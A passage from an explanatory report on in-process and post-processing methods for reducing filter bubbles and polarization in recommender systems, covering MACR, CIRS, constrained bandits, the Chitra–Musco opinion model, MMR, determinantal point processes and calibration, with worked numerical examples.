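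CD-CGCN trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, tries to guess from the vector of a user or item which community it belongs to. The recommender learns to predict choices while making that guess harder:

loss = recommendation loss − λ × discriminator's loss.

The minus sign rewards the recommender when the discriminator fails. If the vectors no longer reveal the community, an item from outside can score as well as one from inside. Two further changes support this. Training takes more of its examples of unchosen items from the user's own community, which pushes those items away from the user. The final score combines the new model's score with the original model's, giving the new model more weight for users with narrower histories.

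When applied to LightGCN, a widely used recommender that learns from the network of users and items, the method reduced the share of top-twenty recommendations from the user's own community from 80.8% to 74.0% on Amazon book data. Recall, the proportion of users' later choices that the list contained, rose from 0.0416 to 0.0447. On Gowalla, the share fell only from 90.9% to 88.6%, so the recommendations remained narrower than users' own histories. Without the mixing step, the share on the Amazon data dropped to 62.4%, but recall fell to 0.0402, below the unmodified recommender's.

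Recommending fewer items from a user's own community does not always widen the range of communities they see, either. On film data, three of the four recommenders that Tang and colleagues modified spread their top twenty recommendations slightly less evenly across communities than before. Users received more items from outside their own community, but those items seem to have been more concentrated in a few other communities.

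CD-CGCN is more general than TD-VAE-CF because it works with several kinds of recommender and infers its groups from users' behaviour. It has not replaced TD-VAE-CF for politics, because its data cover places, books and films. In a political feed, it might group both parties' supporters together because they share an interest in politics. It would then treat an article from the opposing side as part of the bubble and replace it with one on an unrelated topic, such as cooking.

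*FacetCRS* (2026) adds detail to the user's profile by learning several facets of their preferences in a conversational recommender. It had the lowest isolation index and the widest coverage of the methods compared on both datasets. These measures again concern range across facets and topics, not political views.

Studies in this area often use the same data to define the bubble, train the remedy and measure the result. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) proposes a partial solution, a measure called bubble escape potential, which uses simulation to estimate how severely a recommender confines users and separates this estimate from the modelling of their preferences. The results for the methods above do not use this measure.

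### Subtracting what is not preference

Since clicks reflect exposure as well as taste, counterfactual methods estimate what the score would be if only a cause other than taste were at work, and subtract that part. MACR, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, does this for popularity. During training it computes

score = M × P × U,

where M is the match between user and item, P is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the item, and U is a similar number that depends only on the user. Two extra terms in the loss train P and U to predict clicks on their own. P therefore comes to reflect popularity, and U reflects how readily the user clicks on anything. When the system recommends, it subtracts the score an item would get if every item matched the user equally, at a fixed level c:

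score = M × P × U − c × P × U = (M − c) × P × U.

If U = 1, a mainstream article with M = 3 and P = 0.9 scores 2.7, and a niche article with M = 4 and P = 0.6 scores 2.4. The mainstream article therefore ranks first, although it suits the user less. With c = 2, the scores become 0.9 and 1.2, so the niche article ranks first.

If c is too large, popularity counts against an article. With c = 5, both scores are negative, at −1.8 and −0.6. An obscure third article with M = 3.5 and P = 0.1 would score −0.15 and rank above the niche one, even though the niche one suits the user better. In the tests on Adressa with LightGCN, the hit rate rose until c reached about 29, on that model's scale, and then fell.

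In the formula, U multiplies all of a user's item scores by the same amount, so it cannot change the order of that user's list and matters only in training. Consistent with this, leaving out the user part in the experiments reduced the hit rate only from 0.140 to 0.137, while leaving out the item part reduced it to 0.116.

Across the five datasets, MACR raised the hit rate by an average of 153% over matrix factorization and 242% over LightGCN. Much of the average gain comes from Globo, a dataset in which a few news stories receive nearly all the clicks. LightGCN's hit rate rose from 0.017 to 0.132 on Globo, compared with 0.123 to 0.158 on Adressa. All the figures come from the test sets in which popular items have no advantage, so they do not show that MACR would predict future clicks better on a real platform.

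MACR infers popularity from the log and needs no labels. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores other causes of clicks, such as an item's quality or category. If an article is popular because it is good, MACR also subtracts some of the effect of its quality from the score. The method doesn't remove the effect of agreement with the user's politics, which it treats as part of the match between user and item. Separating political agreement from the rest of the match would require stance labels and another branch in the model. MACR also assumes one score per item, so Ghost's code-level correction replaces it in recommenders that generate lists.

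Repetition is a second cause that has little to do with lasting taste. In *CIRS*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied more than 34 million views by 7,176 users of the video platform Kuaishou during one week in August 2020. Users watched a smaller share of a video and spent less time in its comments when they had seen more videos with the same category tag in the past hour, or had seen the last one more recently. The data are observational, and people who have seen many similar videos in an hour may also be tired from watching.

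CIRS turns this into a formula:

satisfaction = interest / (1 + over-exposure).

A video with an interest of 0.8 and an over-exposure of 1 yields a satisfaction of 0.4, so a fresh video with an interest of only 0.5 is the better choice. Over-exposure adds up the effect of each earlier video in the session:

over-exposure = a × b × Σ exp(−(time since the video / τ) × distance).

The factor a is the user's sensitivity to repetition, b is how quickly this kind of item becomes tiresome, τ sets how fast the effect fades, and distance measures how much two videos' tags differ. If two videos have identical tags, the distance is 0, so the earlier one counts in full however long ago the user saw it. The effect fades only for videos with different tags, which seems unintended.

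CIRS relies on tags to identify similar videos. Kuaishou's data had 31 tags, for categories such as food or sports. If all political videos share a tag, the formula counts a left-wing video shown after a right-wing one as repetition and lowers its score. A recommender could satisfy CIRS by alternating football with political videos the user already agrees with.

### Rewarding variety over a whole session

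The methods so far mostly judge each recommendation by itself. Reinforcement learning trains a recommender on the results of a sequence. At each step the system observes the user's history, recommends something and receives a reward, and it learns a policy, a rule for choosing, that makes the total as large as possible. Wang and colleagues describe a reward that mixes two goals:

reward = η × accuracy + (1 − η) × diversity.

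Suppose an agreeing article has an accuracy of 0.9 and a diversity of 0, while an opposing one has an accuracy of 0.6 and a diversity of 1. With a weight of η = 0.8 on accuracy and 1 − η on diversity, their rewards are 0.72 and 0.68, so the agreeing article ranks higher. Below about η = 0.77, the opposing article ranks higher; at η = 0.7, for example, the rewards are 0.63 and 0.72. Over a sequence of recommendations, later rewards count too, so a recommendation that makes the user close the app forfeits all the rewards that would have followed.

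CIRS uses this second effect and has no separate term for diversity. Its reward is the satisfaction predicted by the formula. Because repetition lowers satisfaction, a policy that plans ahead can increase its total reward by varying the videos. Training on real users would be slow and would expose them to a partly trained system, so Gao and colleagues first fit the satisfaction model to logged data and then trained the policy on that model.

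The simulator used to test CIRS was based on a Kuaishou dataset in which nearly every user had watched nearly every video, so it could look up real reactions. Simulated users left when a video was too similar to recent ones. CIRS achieved the highest total satisfaction per session and learned to keep users for the maximum of 100 videos. A simpler method that balanced trying new videos against repeating successful ones achieved the highest satisfaction per video but had the shortest sessions.

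In the simulator, bored users leave, which is close to the assumption behind CIRS, so the test favours CIRS. Even so, CIRS lost its advantage when the simulated users were most easily bored, doing no better than the conventional model from which its policy had learned. CIRS is also designed to lengthen sessions, which a platform may want for reasons unrelated to diversity.

Generative recommenders can learn from such rewards without the separate policy that CIRS needs, but the labelling problem remains. If the diversity term counts topics, the policy learns to vary topics. Counting stances requires accurate stance labels, because training will otherwise teach the policy to recommend items that are mislabelled as different.

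### Limiting each side's share

A weight such as λ or η states how much diversity is worth but promises no particular amount of it. Constrained optimization fixes the amount first and maximizes clicks within it. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, apply it to bandits, algorithms that learn what a user likes by trying options and observing the response. A bandit keeps a probability for each article and draws the next one accordingly. Left alone, it shifts nearly all the probability to whatever the user clicks on most. The constraint is

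minimum share ≤ total probability of the group's articles ≤ maximum share,

and it applies to each group of articles at every step. With a maximum of 75% for both Republican and Democratic articles, at least a quarter of what a Republican sees leans Democratic, provided those are the only two groups. Within each group, the algorithm may still personalize freely.

The faster of their two algorithms works as follows:

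1. Keep the average click rate of each article so far.
2. Find the probabilities that would earn the most clicks at those rates without breaking a limit.
3. Draw an article from these probabilities or, with a small chance that shrinks over time, from a fixed mix that also respects the limits.
4. Record whether the user clicks, update the average and repeat.

When the groups do not overlap, the second step is simple. If the four articles' original scores were click rates, the algorithm would show A 75% of the time and D 25%, for an average click rate of 0.825, compared with 0.90 without the limit. The loss of 0.075 is the minimum share, 0.25, times the 0.30 gap between the two sides' best articles. Celis and colleagues found the same relationship in artificial data with a gap of 0.1, where the reward fell by about a tenth of the minimum share. The reward fell noticeably more when they ran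 an ordinary bandit and then mixed in random articles until the limits held, because random articles are usually not the best of the other group.

The real data came from 24 people paid to read news for four weeks. Cleaning left 21 readers and 3,403 articles. The groups were seven topics, such as science and sports, so this experiment did not test political balance. It assumed that readers got nothing from topics they had never read. Under moderate limits, the algorithms still did clearly better than random choice, but under the tightest limits they had almost no advantage.

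The published version, *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (2019), is more relevant here than these tests because it uses a collection of conservative and liberal news articles. It also lets users set the limits. The prototype in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) displays an ordinary news feed beside a constrained one, with articles labeled by AllSides bias ratings. If a user repeatedly clicks on liberal articles, the ordinary feed can become entirely liberal, while the constrained feed stops at 80% liberal by default. The user can change that limit with sliders.

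Wrong labels do disproportionate damage here because the algorithm favours the article in each group that the user clicks on most. Suppose one in ten articles labelled conservative argues a liberal position. A random draw from the conservative group would be wrong one time in ten, but the article a liberal user clicks on most may well be a mislabelled one. The algorithm could fill the whole conservative quota with articles that share the user's views while appearing to meet every limit. Labels based on a publication's general leaning carry this risk, since a conservative newspaper can print a liberal column.

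Where to set the limits is an open problem, according to Kapoor and colleagues. A minimum of 20% for every category would force content on users even if nobody wants it. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (2023) bases the minimum on what other users see, so that everyone sees at least a little of any category the platform shows to some users. A category that interests nobody can then disappear from all feeds, but one with a large following on one side must also appear in the other side's feeds.

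## A model of a platform that adds a penalty to its own objective

Tests of in-process methods mostly measure what users see or click, not what they come to think. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) models how people's opinions respond when a platform influences who hears from whom. In the model, a platform that tries to reduce disagreement among its users increases their polarization, but adding a penalty to the platform's objective prevents most of that increase. The conference version appeared in 2020 as *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization*.

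The survey by Wang and colleagues lists changes to network ties separately from pre-, in- and post-processing. The penalty still fits best with the in-process methods, because it changes the objective the platform uses to decide what to show, and there is no finished list to edit.

### Opinions as repeated averages

The model builds on a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person i has an inner opinion sᵢ, which never changes, and an expressed opinion zᵢ, which does. Both lie between −1 and 1, the two extremes on some issue. The strength of a tie, wᵢⱼ, stands for how much persons i and j interact. At every step, each person takes a weighted average:

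new zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ).

A person's inner opinion has a weight of 1, and each neighbour's expressed opinion is weighted by the strength of the tie. *Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design* (Kühne, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two people with inner opinions of 1 and 0 and a tie of strength 1. After one step, both express 0.5. After the next, they express 0.75 and 0.25. The swings then shrink until their expressed opinions settle at 2/3 and 1/3.

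Opinions settle in this way on any network, at

z* = (L + I)⁻¹s.

Here s lists the inner opinions and z* the final expressed ones. I is the identity matrix, and L, the Laplacian, is a table with each person's total interaction on the diagonal and minus the tie strengths everywhere else. The formula solves one equation per person, all at once:

zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ) = sᵢ.

For the first person in the example, this gives 2/3 + 1 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1. A person with no ties expresses their inner opinion.

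### The network administrator

Chitra and Musco add a "network administrator", who stands for the platform and adjusts the ties. Two quantities matter. Polarization is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average expressed opinion. Disagreement counts only people who interact: it adds up, over all ties, the tie's strength times the squared difference between the two expressed opinions. The administrator wants low disagreement, on the theory that people engage more with content they agree with. Each round has two steps:

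1. Users average until their opinions settle.
2. The administrator takes those opinions as fixed and changes the tie strengths to make disagreement as small as possible.

Unconstrained, the administrator would cut every tie, so the model imposes two limits. Each user's total interaction must stay the same, since a platform does not want people to spend less time on it. The overall change is also capped, so that the square root of the sum of squared changes in tie strength stays below ε times the same figure for the original strengths. At ε = 0.5, the administrator could change every tie by almost half, or remove almost a quarter of equally strong ties and spread their weight thinly over many other pairs.

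In the two-person example, this strategy increases the disagreement it is meant to reduce when Kühne and colleagues drop the constant total and let the tie change by 20%. The administrator sees a difference of 1/3, cuts the tie to 0.8 and expects disagreement to fall from 0.111 to 0.089. But with a weaker tie, each person moves back towards their inner opinion, so disagreement rises to 0.118 and polarization rises from 0.056 to 0.074. Strengthening the tie to 1.2 would have lowered disagreement to 0.104 and polarization to 0.043.

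Chitra and Musco explain the rise in polarization with a "conservation law". At equilibrium,

polarization + 2 × disagreement + internal conflict = a constant,

where internal conflict is the sum of squared gaps between people's expressed and inner opinions. They argue informally that users, by averaging, maximize polarization plus disagreement, so an administrator who pushes disagreement down leaves polarization to go up. As a proof this fails, because the law holds only at equilibrium. If the two people in the example just voiced their inner opinions, polarization plus disagreement would be 1.5, far above the 0.17 at equilibrium.

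A later theorem supports the conclusion better. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco, 2021) proved that the sum of polarization and disagreement rises whenever a tie between people who differ a lot is replaced by one between people who differ little. The administrator makes the same kind of replacement with fractions of ties, so if disagreement falls as intended, polarization has to rise by at least as much.

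### Few ties across two groups

How far it rises depends on how many ties cross the divide. Suppose a network has two groups of n people, with inner opinions of 1 in one and −1 in the other. Two people in the same group have a tie with probability p, and two people in different groups with the smaller probability q. The groups then settle at opinions of plus and minus 1/(2nq + 1), and squaring that for all 2n people gives

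polarization = 2n / (2nq + 1)².

The probability p does not appear in the formula because members of a group express the same opinion, so averaging with more of them changes nothing. Polarization depends on nq, the average number of ties each person has to the other group, and is roughly inversely proportional to its square. The table applies the formula to 200 people, for whom the maximum polarization is 200, and also gives the disagreement that results from the same opinions.

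| q | Cross-group ties per person | Expressed opinions | Polarization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | ±0.09 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 1 | ±0.33 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | ±0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | ±0.91 | 165 | 17 |

Cutting cross-group ties from five per person to one multiplies polarization by 13. Chitra and Musco call the state in the first row a "fragile consensus": people with opposite inner opinions express nearly the same opinions, but only because of a few ties. Disagreement more than doubles between the first two rows, so an administrator who cuts cross-group ties to reduce disagreement will at first increase it. Disagreement does not return to its starting level until each person has only a twentieth of a tie to the other group, and by then the network is close to its maximum polarization.

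The formula is exact if every pair has a tie of average strength. In a large random network, it holds up to a constant factor with high probability if people average at least one cross-group tie and enough ties within their group.

### The Twitter and Reddit experiments

Chitra and Musco ran the model on two small networks that other researchers had collected. The Twitter network has 548 users and 3,638 ties, which represent interactions in the debate over Delhi's 2013 legislative election. The Reddit network has 556 users who posted in the politics forum and 8,969 ties. Two of these users have a tie if they both posted in at least two other forums.

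The remedy is to have the administrator minimize

disagreement + γ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared tie strengths and γ sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does in a training objective. Because each user's total is fixed, the sum is smallest when interaction is spread evenly. Ten ties of strength 1 have squares that add up to 10, while five ties of strength 2 give 20. The penalty therefore discourages the administrator from concentrating a user's attention on a few people, whatever their opinions.

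| Network | Measure | Without penalty | With γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Polarization | About 700 times as high at ε = 0.5 | At most 4% higher |
| Twitter | Polarization | About 60 times as high at ε = 0.5 | At most 4% higher |
| Reddit | Disagreement | Higher for ε below 0.7 | At most 5% higher |
| Twitter | Disagreement | Up to about 60% lower | At most 5% higher |

The June 2019 preprint and the August 2019 workshop paper give the same figures. Kühne and colleagues later reran the published code on the Reddit network with ε = 0.2. Without the penalty, polarization rose by 128.7% and disagreement by 41.4%. With it, polarization fell by 0.7% and disagreement rose by 0.3%. The rerun reproduced the direction of the Reddit result, though at this setting the increase without the penalty was far smaller than 700-fold.

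Chitra and Musco say the penalty does little harm to the platform's objective, since disagreement rises by no more than 5% compared with doing nothing. But a platform deciding whether to adopt the penalty would compare it with filtering without the penalty. On Twitter, according to the charts in their workshop paper, the platform would give up a reduction in disagreement of as much as 60%. On Reddit, it would be better off with the penalty for any ε below 0.7, because filtering without the penalty works against the platform's goal of reducing disagreement.

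The benefit also depends on how far apart people already are. In a network of four people, two on each side, suppose every pair has a tie of strength 1. If the sides' expressed opinions are 0.1 apart, an administrator with γ = 0.2 weakens each cross-side tie by only 0.4% in the first round, because the disagreement saved is tiny next to the penalty. If they are 1 apart, the same γ allows a 42% cut, provided the cap permits it. A γ that protects a network near consensus could therefore do much less for a polarized one.

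The 700-fold rise in polarization on the Reddit network is large partly because the network started very near consensus. Polarization cannot exceed the number of users, which is 556, so it must have started at no more than about 0.8. At the start, the typical user was within 0.04 of the average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1.

### A platform that looks ahead

The administrator polarizes the network by ignoring how people will respond. Kühne and colleagues built an alternative, BeeRS, which has the same goal and limits but calculates how changing each tie would shift everyone's final opinions. On the Reddit network, BeeRS cut disagreement by 21.5% and polarization by 40.2%. It mostly strengthened ties between people on opposite sides of the average opinion and weakened ties within each side, while the original administrator did the reverse.

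Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, then, a platform can reduce disagreement without polarizing anyone, and with enough foresight it doesn't need the penalty. But BeeRS relies on the rule more heavily than the penalty does. It deliberately puts people with opposing views in closer contact and, unlike the penalty, depends on them not hardening their views in response. If they did, both polarization and disagreement could rise.

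### Whether platforms gain from agreement

The administrator's goal is the most doubtful premise. Evidence that ranking for engagement promotes hostile posts about the other side suggests that some disagreement benefits the platform. Separation might still please users in the model, because it lowers the sum of disagreement and internal conflict, which they try to minimize by averaging. By the conservation law, any change that raises polarization plus disagreement lowers this sum by the same amount.

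In *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, Wang and Kleinberg (2023) describe a paradox in which friend suggestions that reduce polarization and disagreement could leave people more stressed. They also compared 13 algorithms for suggesting friends on real networks and found that some of the more accurate ones were better at reducing the sum of polarization and disagreement, so suggestions that users find relevant do not always divide them.

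Wang and Kleinberg proved that adding a tie never increases that sum in this model. Their result is compatible with Chitra and Musco's because they add ties without weakening existing ones, while Chitra and Musco's administrator can strengthen one tie only by weakening others. A friend suggestion resembles the first case, while a feed is closer to the second because each post takes the place of another.

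Polarization can also arise in the model when the platform does not favor agreement. In simulations, Bhalla and colleagues removed 10% of the ties at each step, with a higher chance of removal for ties with more disagreement, and replaced them with ties between friends of friends. The removals represented users dropping people they disagreed with, and the new ties represented platform suggestions made without regard to opinion. Polarization rose sharply, except in dense random networks, where friends of friends are nearly random people anyway. Polarization stayed low when either the removals or the suggestions were random. The two-group formulas for polarization and disagreement matched the simulations well.

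These results suggest that the danger depends less on the platform's motive and that different remedies could help. Random suggestions kept polarization low, and protecting a small percentage of ties from removal, such as those to relatives and colleagues, largely did too. Bhalla and colleagues did not test the penalty on concentrated ties. Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla call their model "highly stylized" in their slides for a 2023 workshop, *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics*.

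The answer may change again once users and authors can respond. In *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks*, an economic model from the same period, curation increases polarization when the network is fixed, but its effect is less clear when it also influences how many friends people follow and how good the content is.

### Whether opinions average

Wang and Kleinberg cite a survey which found that the Friedkin–Johnsen rule was the only model of opinion dynamics whose predictions had been confirmed by a sustained series of experiments with human subjects. But the rule optimistically assumes that a stronger tie always pulls two people's opinions closer together, and that nobody discounts a neighbour's opinion because the neighbour is on the other side. It can therefore represent a filter bubble, in which ties to the other side are weak or missing, but not an echo chamber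 in Nguyen's sense, in which members hear outsiders but distrust them.

In the Niskanen Center interview *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a researcher describes a large experiment in which Facebook users saw less content from like-minded sources for three months around the 2020 US election. They saw more from people and groups with other leanings, but none of the eight main outcomes, which included affective polarization and ideological extremity, changed by a statistically significant amount. If opinions averaged as the rule assumes, they should have moved towards the middle. Three months may be too short for that, and the feed is only one of the places where people hear opinions. Either explanation would mean that changing ties on one platform has a smaller or slower effect than in the model.

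### Inner opinions from sentiment scores

Nobody can observe inner opinions, so Chitra and Musco calculated them from expressed ones. They averaged the sentiment scores of each user's posts, treated the averages as the settled expressed opinions z, computed the inner opinions as s = (L + I)z, and clipped any values outside the range from −1 to 1. They call the result a rough estimate.

The calculation greatly magnifies errors because it sets a user's inner opinion equal to the expressed one plus the sum of its differences from each neighbour's expressed opinion. Reddit users in the data average 32 ties. If a user with 32 ties scores 0.05 above the neighbours' average, the estimated inner opinion is 1.6 above the expressed one, which usually puts it at the end of the scale. Software that misreads a few sarcastic posts could easily produce a gap of 0.05. The calculation may therefore have turned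 noise into extreme inner opinions that dense ties hid until the administrator weakened them. That would help to explain why polarization rose so much more on Reddit than on Twitter, where users average 13 ties.

The ties in the Reddit network are also uncertain. Two people who both post in forums about cooking and football are linked as if they influence each other, though they may never have read each other's comments.

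*Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes the result as small changes in tie strength causing significant increases in polarization, and *Rewiring the Majority* (2026) still uses the data as a test network called "Twitter-Chitra". Neither the 700-fold nor the 60-fold increase should serve as an estimate for a real platform. The two-group formula, which doesn't depend on sentiment scores, is better evidence that having few cross-group ties makes a network fragile.

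### From tie strengths to a ranked feed

No platform has a setting for the strength of a tie. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three ways posts spread: to subscribers, through a network as users pass them on, and by an algorithm's choice. Platforms mix all three. Tie strengths describe the first two fairly well but fit a feed of strangers' videos badly, because the recommender there can change what a user sees without changing any relationship.

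The closest equivalent in a ranking system would be a penalty on how unevenly a user's feed draws on different authors. For a feed of 20 posts, the squared numbers of posts per author add up to 20 if every post has a different author, and to 40 if 10 authors have two posts each. This penalty would be easy to compute and needs no political labels, but it would be just as low for 20 authors who all agree as for 20 who disagree. In the model, spreading interaction evenly over everyone in the network necessarily reaches the other side, but a recommender chooses only from the authors in its candidate set, who may already lean one way.

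The model also assumes that total interaction stays constant, but recommenders often increase how much people see, which may itself affect polarization. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), language models played the users of a simulated network. All four kinds of recommendation raised polarization by 0.05 to 0.12 on the study's scale, compared with a baseline in which agents interacted only with their neighbours. The differences shrank when the comparison matched the number of posts the agents saw. If real users respond in the same way, part of the effect comes from the number of posts they see, which a penalty on the distribution of ties does not change.

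Kühne and colleagues tested the effect of changing how widely one source is distributed, which platforms do control. They treated the roughly 3 million nodes of a citation network as users with random inner opinions of −1 or 1, and added a neutral news agency with a limited budget for reaching them. Choosing whose feeds the agency should appear in, and how often, reduced polarization by 38.6%. The model fixes the agency's opinion at zero and assumes every user trusts it enough to average it into their own, so the figure measures what the method can optimize under those assumptions and doesn't predict the effect of a real news outlet.

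## Post-processing methods: reordering, filtering and adding to the list

In-process methods need access to the recommender's training or its scoring formula. Post-processing needs only the scored candidates, so engineers can add it to almost any recommender. Wang and colleagues express most re-ranking methods in one general form. With a single weight, the task is to choose from the candidate set the list that maximizes

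α × relevance + (1 − α) × diversity.

Relevance is usually the sum of the base model's scores for the items on the list. Diversity can be any number calculated from the whole list. At α = 1 the result is the base model's list, and as α falls, the list loses relevance and gains diversity.

Finding the best list takes a lot of computation. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 items from 100, and a feed has to load in a fraction of a second. Most re-rankers therefore build the list one item at a time and consider only the candidates with the highest scores. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on one family of re-rankers and found that studies most often used 100 candidates, though some used 10 or 20 and others 1,000. A small candidate set limits how far relevance can fall, but it also gives the re-ranker fewer items to choose from. In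 the earlier example, if the recommender retrieves only articles A, B and C, the re-ranker cannot show D at any value of α.

### Maximal marginal relevance

*Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) credits the pioneering method of this kind to Carbonell and Goldstein, who argued that people want novelty as well as relevance. Their method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), works as follows:

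1. Put the item with the highest score first.
2. For each remaining candidate, find its similarity to the most similar item already on the list.
3. Calculate α × relevance − (1 − α) × similarity.
4. Add the candidate with the highest result, and repeat from step 2 until the list is full.

In the four-article example, A has the highest score and comes first. The table shows the contest for second place.

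| Candidate | Score | Similarity to A | Result at α = 0.7 | Result at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

At α = 0.7, the user sees A, D and B, in that order. At α = 0.8, C narrowly beats D for third place, so the user sees A, B and C, the same list as without re-ranking. D appears on the screen when α is below about 0.78 and moves up to second place below about 0.74. These thresholds depend on the gaps between the scores, so an α that brings an opposing article to one user may leave another user's list unchanged.

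Choosing D for second place lowers the summed relevance of the top two articles from 1.75 to 1.50. The sum over all three places falls only from 2.55 to 2.35, because B moves to third and C drops out. These sums use the base model's own scores, so they do not show how users would respond or whether retraining would have reduced relevance less.

MMR can never move D into first place, because it ignores similarity when choosing the first item. In the same example, shrinking the weight on agreement moved D into first place when the penalty was strong enough. MMR also never revises an earlier choice. *Re-ranking Based Diversification* (2019) cites a guarantee that selecting items one at a time reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The guarantee holds if adding an item never lowers the total and raises it by less when the list already contains more items. MMR can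 break the first condition. At α = 0.3, adding B to a list that contains A changes the total by 0.255 − 0.63 = −0.375.

Filtering out any third agreeing article has the same effect as the earlier rule that reserved one place in three for an opposing one. D gets in however low its score is, whereas MMR at α = 0.7 would leave out an opposing article with a score of 0.05, since its result would be 0.035 − 0.06 = −0.025. A filter therefore guarantees a share of opposing articles if the candidate set contains enough of them, but it may fill that share with articles the user has no interest in.

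### Similarity of topic and similarity of viewpoint

MMR brought in D, the opposing article, only because its similarity to the others was low. Suppose all four articles discuss the same tax reform and the system compares their wording. D's similarity to A might then be 0.8, which gives D a result of 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18 at α = 0.7, and B keeps second place. A gardening article with the same score as D and a similarity of 0.1 would get 0.39 and beat both. A re-ranker that measures similarity by topic can make a feed more varied without adding any opposing views, and it treats an opposing article on the same subject as repetition.

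*Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) avoids this problem by applying MMR only to news articles already known to be relevant to a given topic. The method measures how far two articles differ on several aspects of framing, meaning which parts of an issue a text emphasizes and how it presents them. The diversity score is a weighted sum of these differences after rescaling. This does address viewpoints, but articles can differ in framing without disagreeing. If one article opposes a tax because it reduces employment and another because it restricts freedom, a list of the two would be diverse in framing but still have a cross-cutting ratio of zero.

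Other re-ranking methods depend on their inputs in the same way. xQuAD rewards items that cover aspects of a subject the list still lacks. These aspects are usually topics, but engineers could define them as political positions if they had the labels. Serendipity methods compare items with the user's history. Wang and colleagues give one version that multiplies an item's usefulness by its unexpectedness, which is 1 minus the item's highest similarity to anything the user has already chosen. If a user's history consists of articles like A, then article B would score 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 and D would score 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the similarity measure compares topics, the gardening article would again score higher than D.

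### Determinantal point processes

MMR compares each candidate only with the most similar item on the list. A determinantal point process takes all the similarities into account at once by giving every possible set of items a value. For two items with relevance scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the value is

q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s²).

This is the determinant of a small matrix built from the scores and similarities, and the same construction works for larger sets. One can picture the determinant as the volume spanned by a set of arrows, one for each item. An arrow's length reflects the item's relevance, and arrows for similar items point in similar directions, so they span little volume.

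The pair A and B has a value of 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.19 ≈ 0.15, while A and D have 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.96 ≈ 0.52. A, B and C have a value of 0.02, compared with 0.08 for A, B and D. The method therefore gives the sets containing D much higher values, whereas MMR at α = 0.8 leaves D out.

The standard determinantal point process has no α. Engineers can give relevance more weight by raising the scores to a higher power, but in this example B would replace D only at a power above about 4.65. Finding the exact best set takes a lot of computation, so practical systems again add one item at a time. The similarities can come from topics or viewpoints. If they come from topics, a determinantal point process, like MMR, doesn't account for differences in viewpoint.

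### Calibration

Calibration gives each user a list whose mix of categories matches the mix in that user's history. Steck (2018), who developed the idea at Netflix, gives the example in *Calibrated Recommendations* of a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A calibrated list of ten would contain seven romances and three action films.

An accurate recommender can easily fail to produce such a list. In a large set of film ratings, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be the viewer's choice as the tenth most popular. But this user is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 times as likely to want a romance as an action film, so the tenth romance is still slightly more likely to be chosen than the top action film. The most accurate list of ten therefore contains only romances and omits the user's minor interest, even though the model has estimated every probability correctly.

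Steck restores it by re-ranking. With the weight written as α, the method looks for the list that maximizes

α × summed relevance − (1 − α) × mismatch.

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

mismatch = Σ p × ln(p / q).

Here p is a category's share of the user's history and q is its share of the list, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. For the user in the example, a list of ten romances has a mismatch of 1.13. Replacing one romance with an action film reduces the mismatch to 0.15, and replacing three reduces it to zero. The first action film brings most of the improvement because the measure is especially sensitive to neglected minor interests.

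The same formula works against diversity for a reader with a one-sided history. If all the political articles someone has read agree with them, a list of ten agreeing articles has a mismatch of zero, and replacing one with an opposing article raises the mismatch to 0.10. Calibration by political stance would thus preserve one-sided reading, which the recommender may have partly caused through the feedback loop. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach likewise warn that calibration can reduce diversity for users who have had a single interest.

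Steck recognized that plain calibration does not help users out of a filter bubble and suggested mixing the target with a more varied one:

new target = β × general mix + (1 − β) × user's own mix.

If the general mix is half agreeing and half opposing articles and β = 0.2, the target for the one-sided reader becomes 90% agreeing and 10% opposing. Choosing the general mix means judging what people ought to see. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a related proposal in which experts set a target for the whole system and the re-ranker combines it with each user's own target.

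Even without this change, calibration can stop a recommender from narrowing what a user consumes. On the Gowalla data, for example, about 90% of recommendations come from the user's own community, and full calibration by community would cut this to 78%, the share in users' histories.

Most calibration research has not tested political uses. Many studies use film genres, and nearly all calibrate one feature at a time. Calibration can also be done in-process, and some recent recommenders do this by including the mismatch between a user's history and the recommendations in the training loss. This approach has the same goal as post-processing calibration and the same weakness with users whose histories are one-sided.

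### Exposure targets across all users

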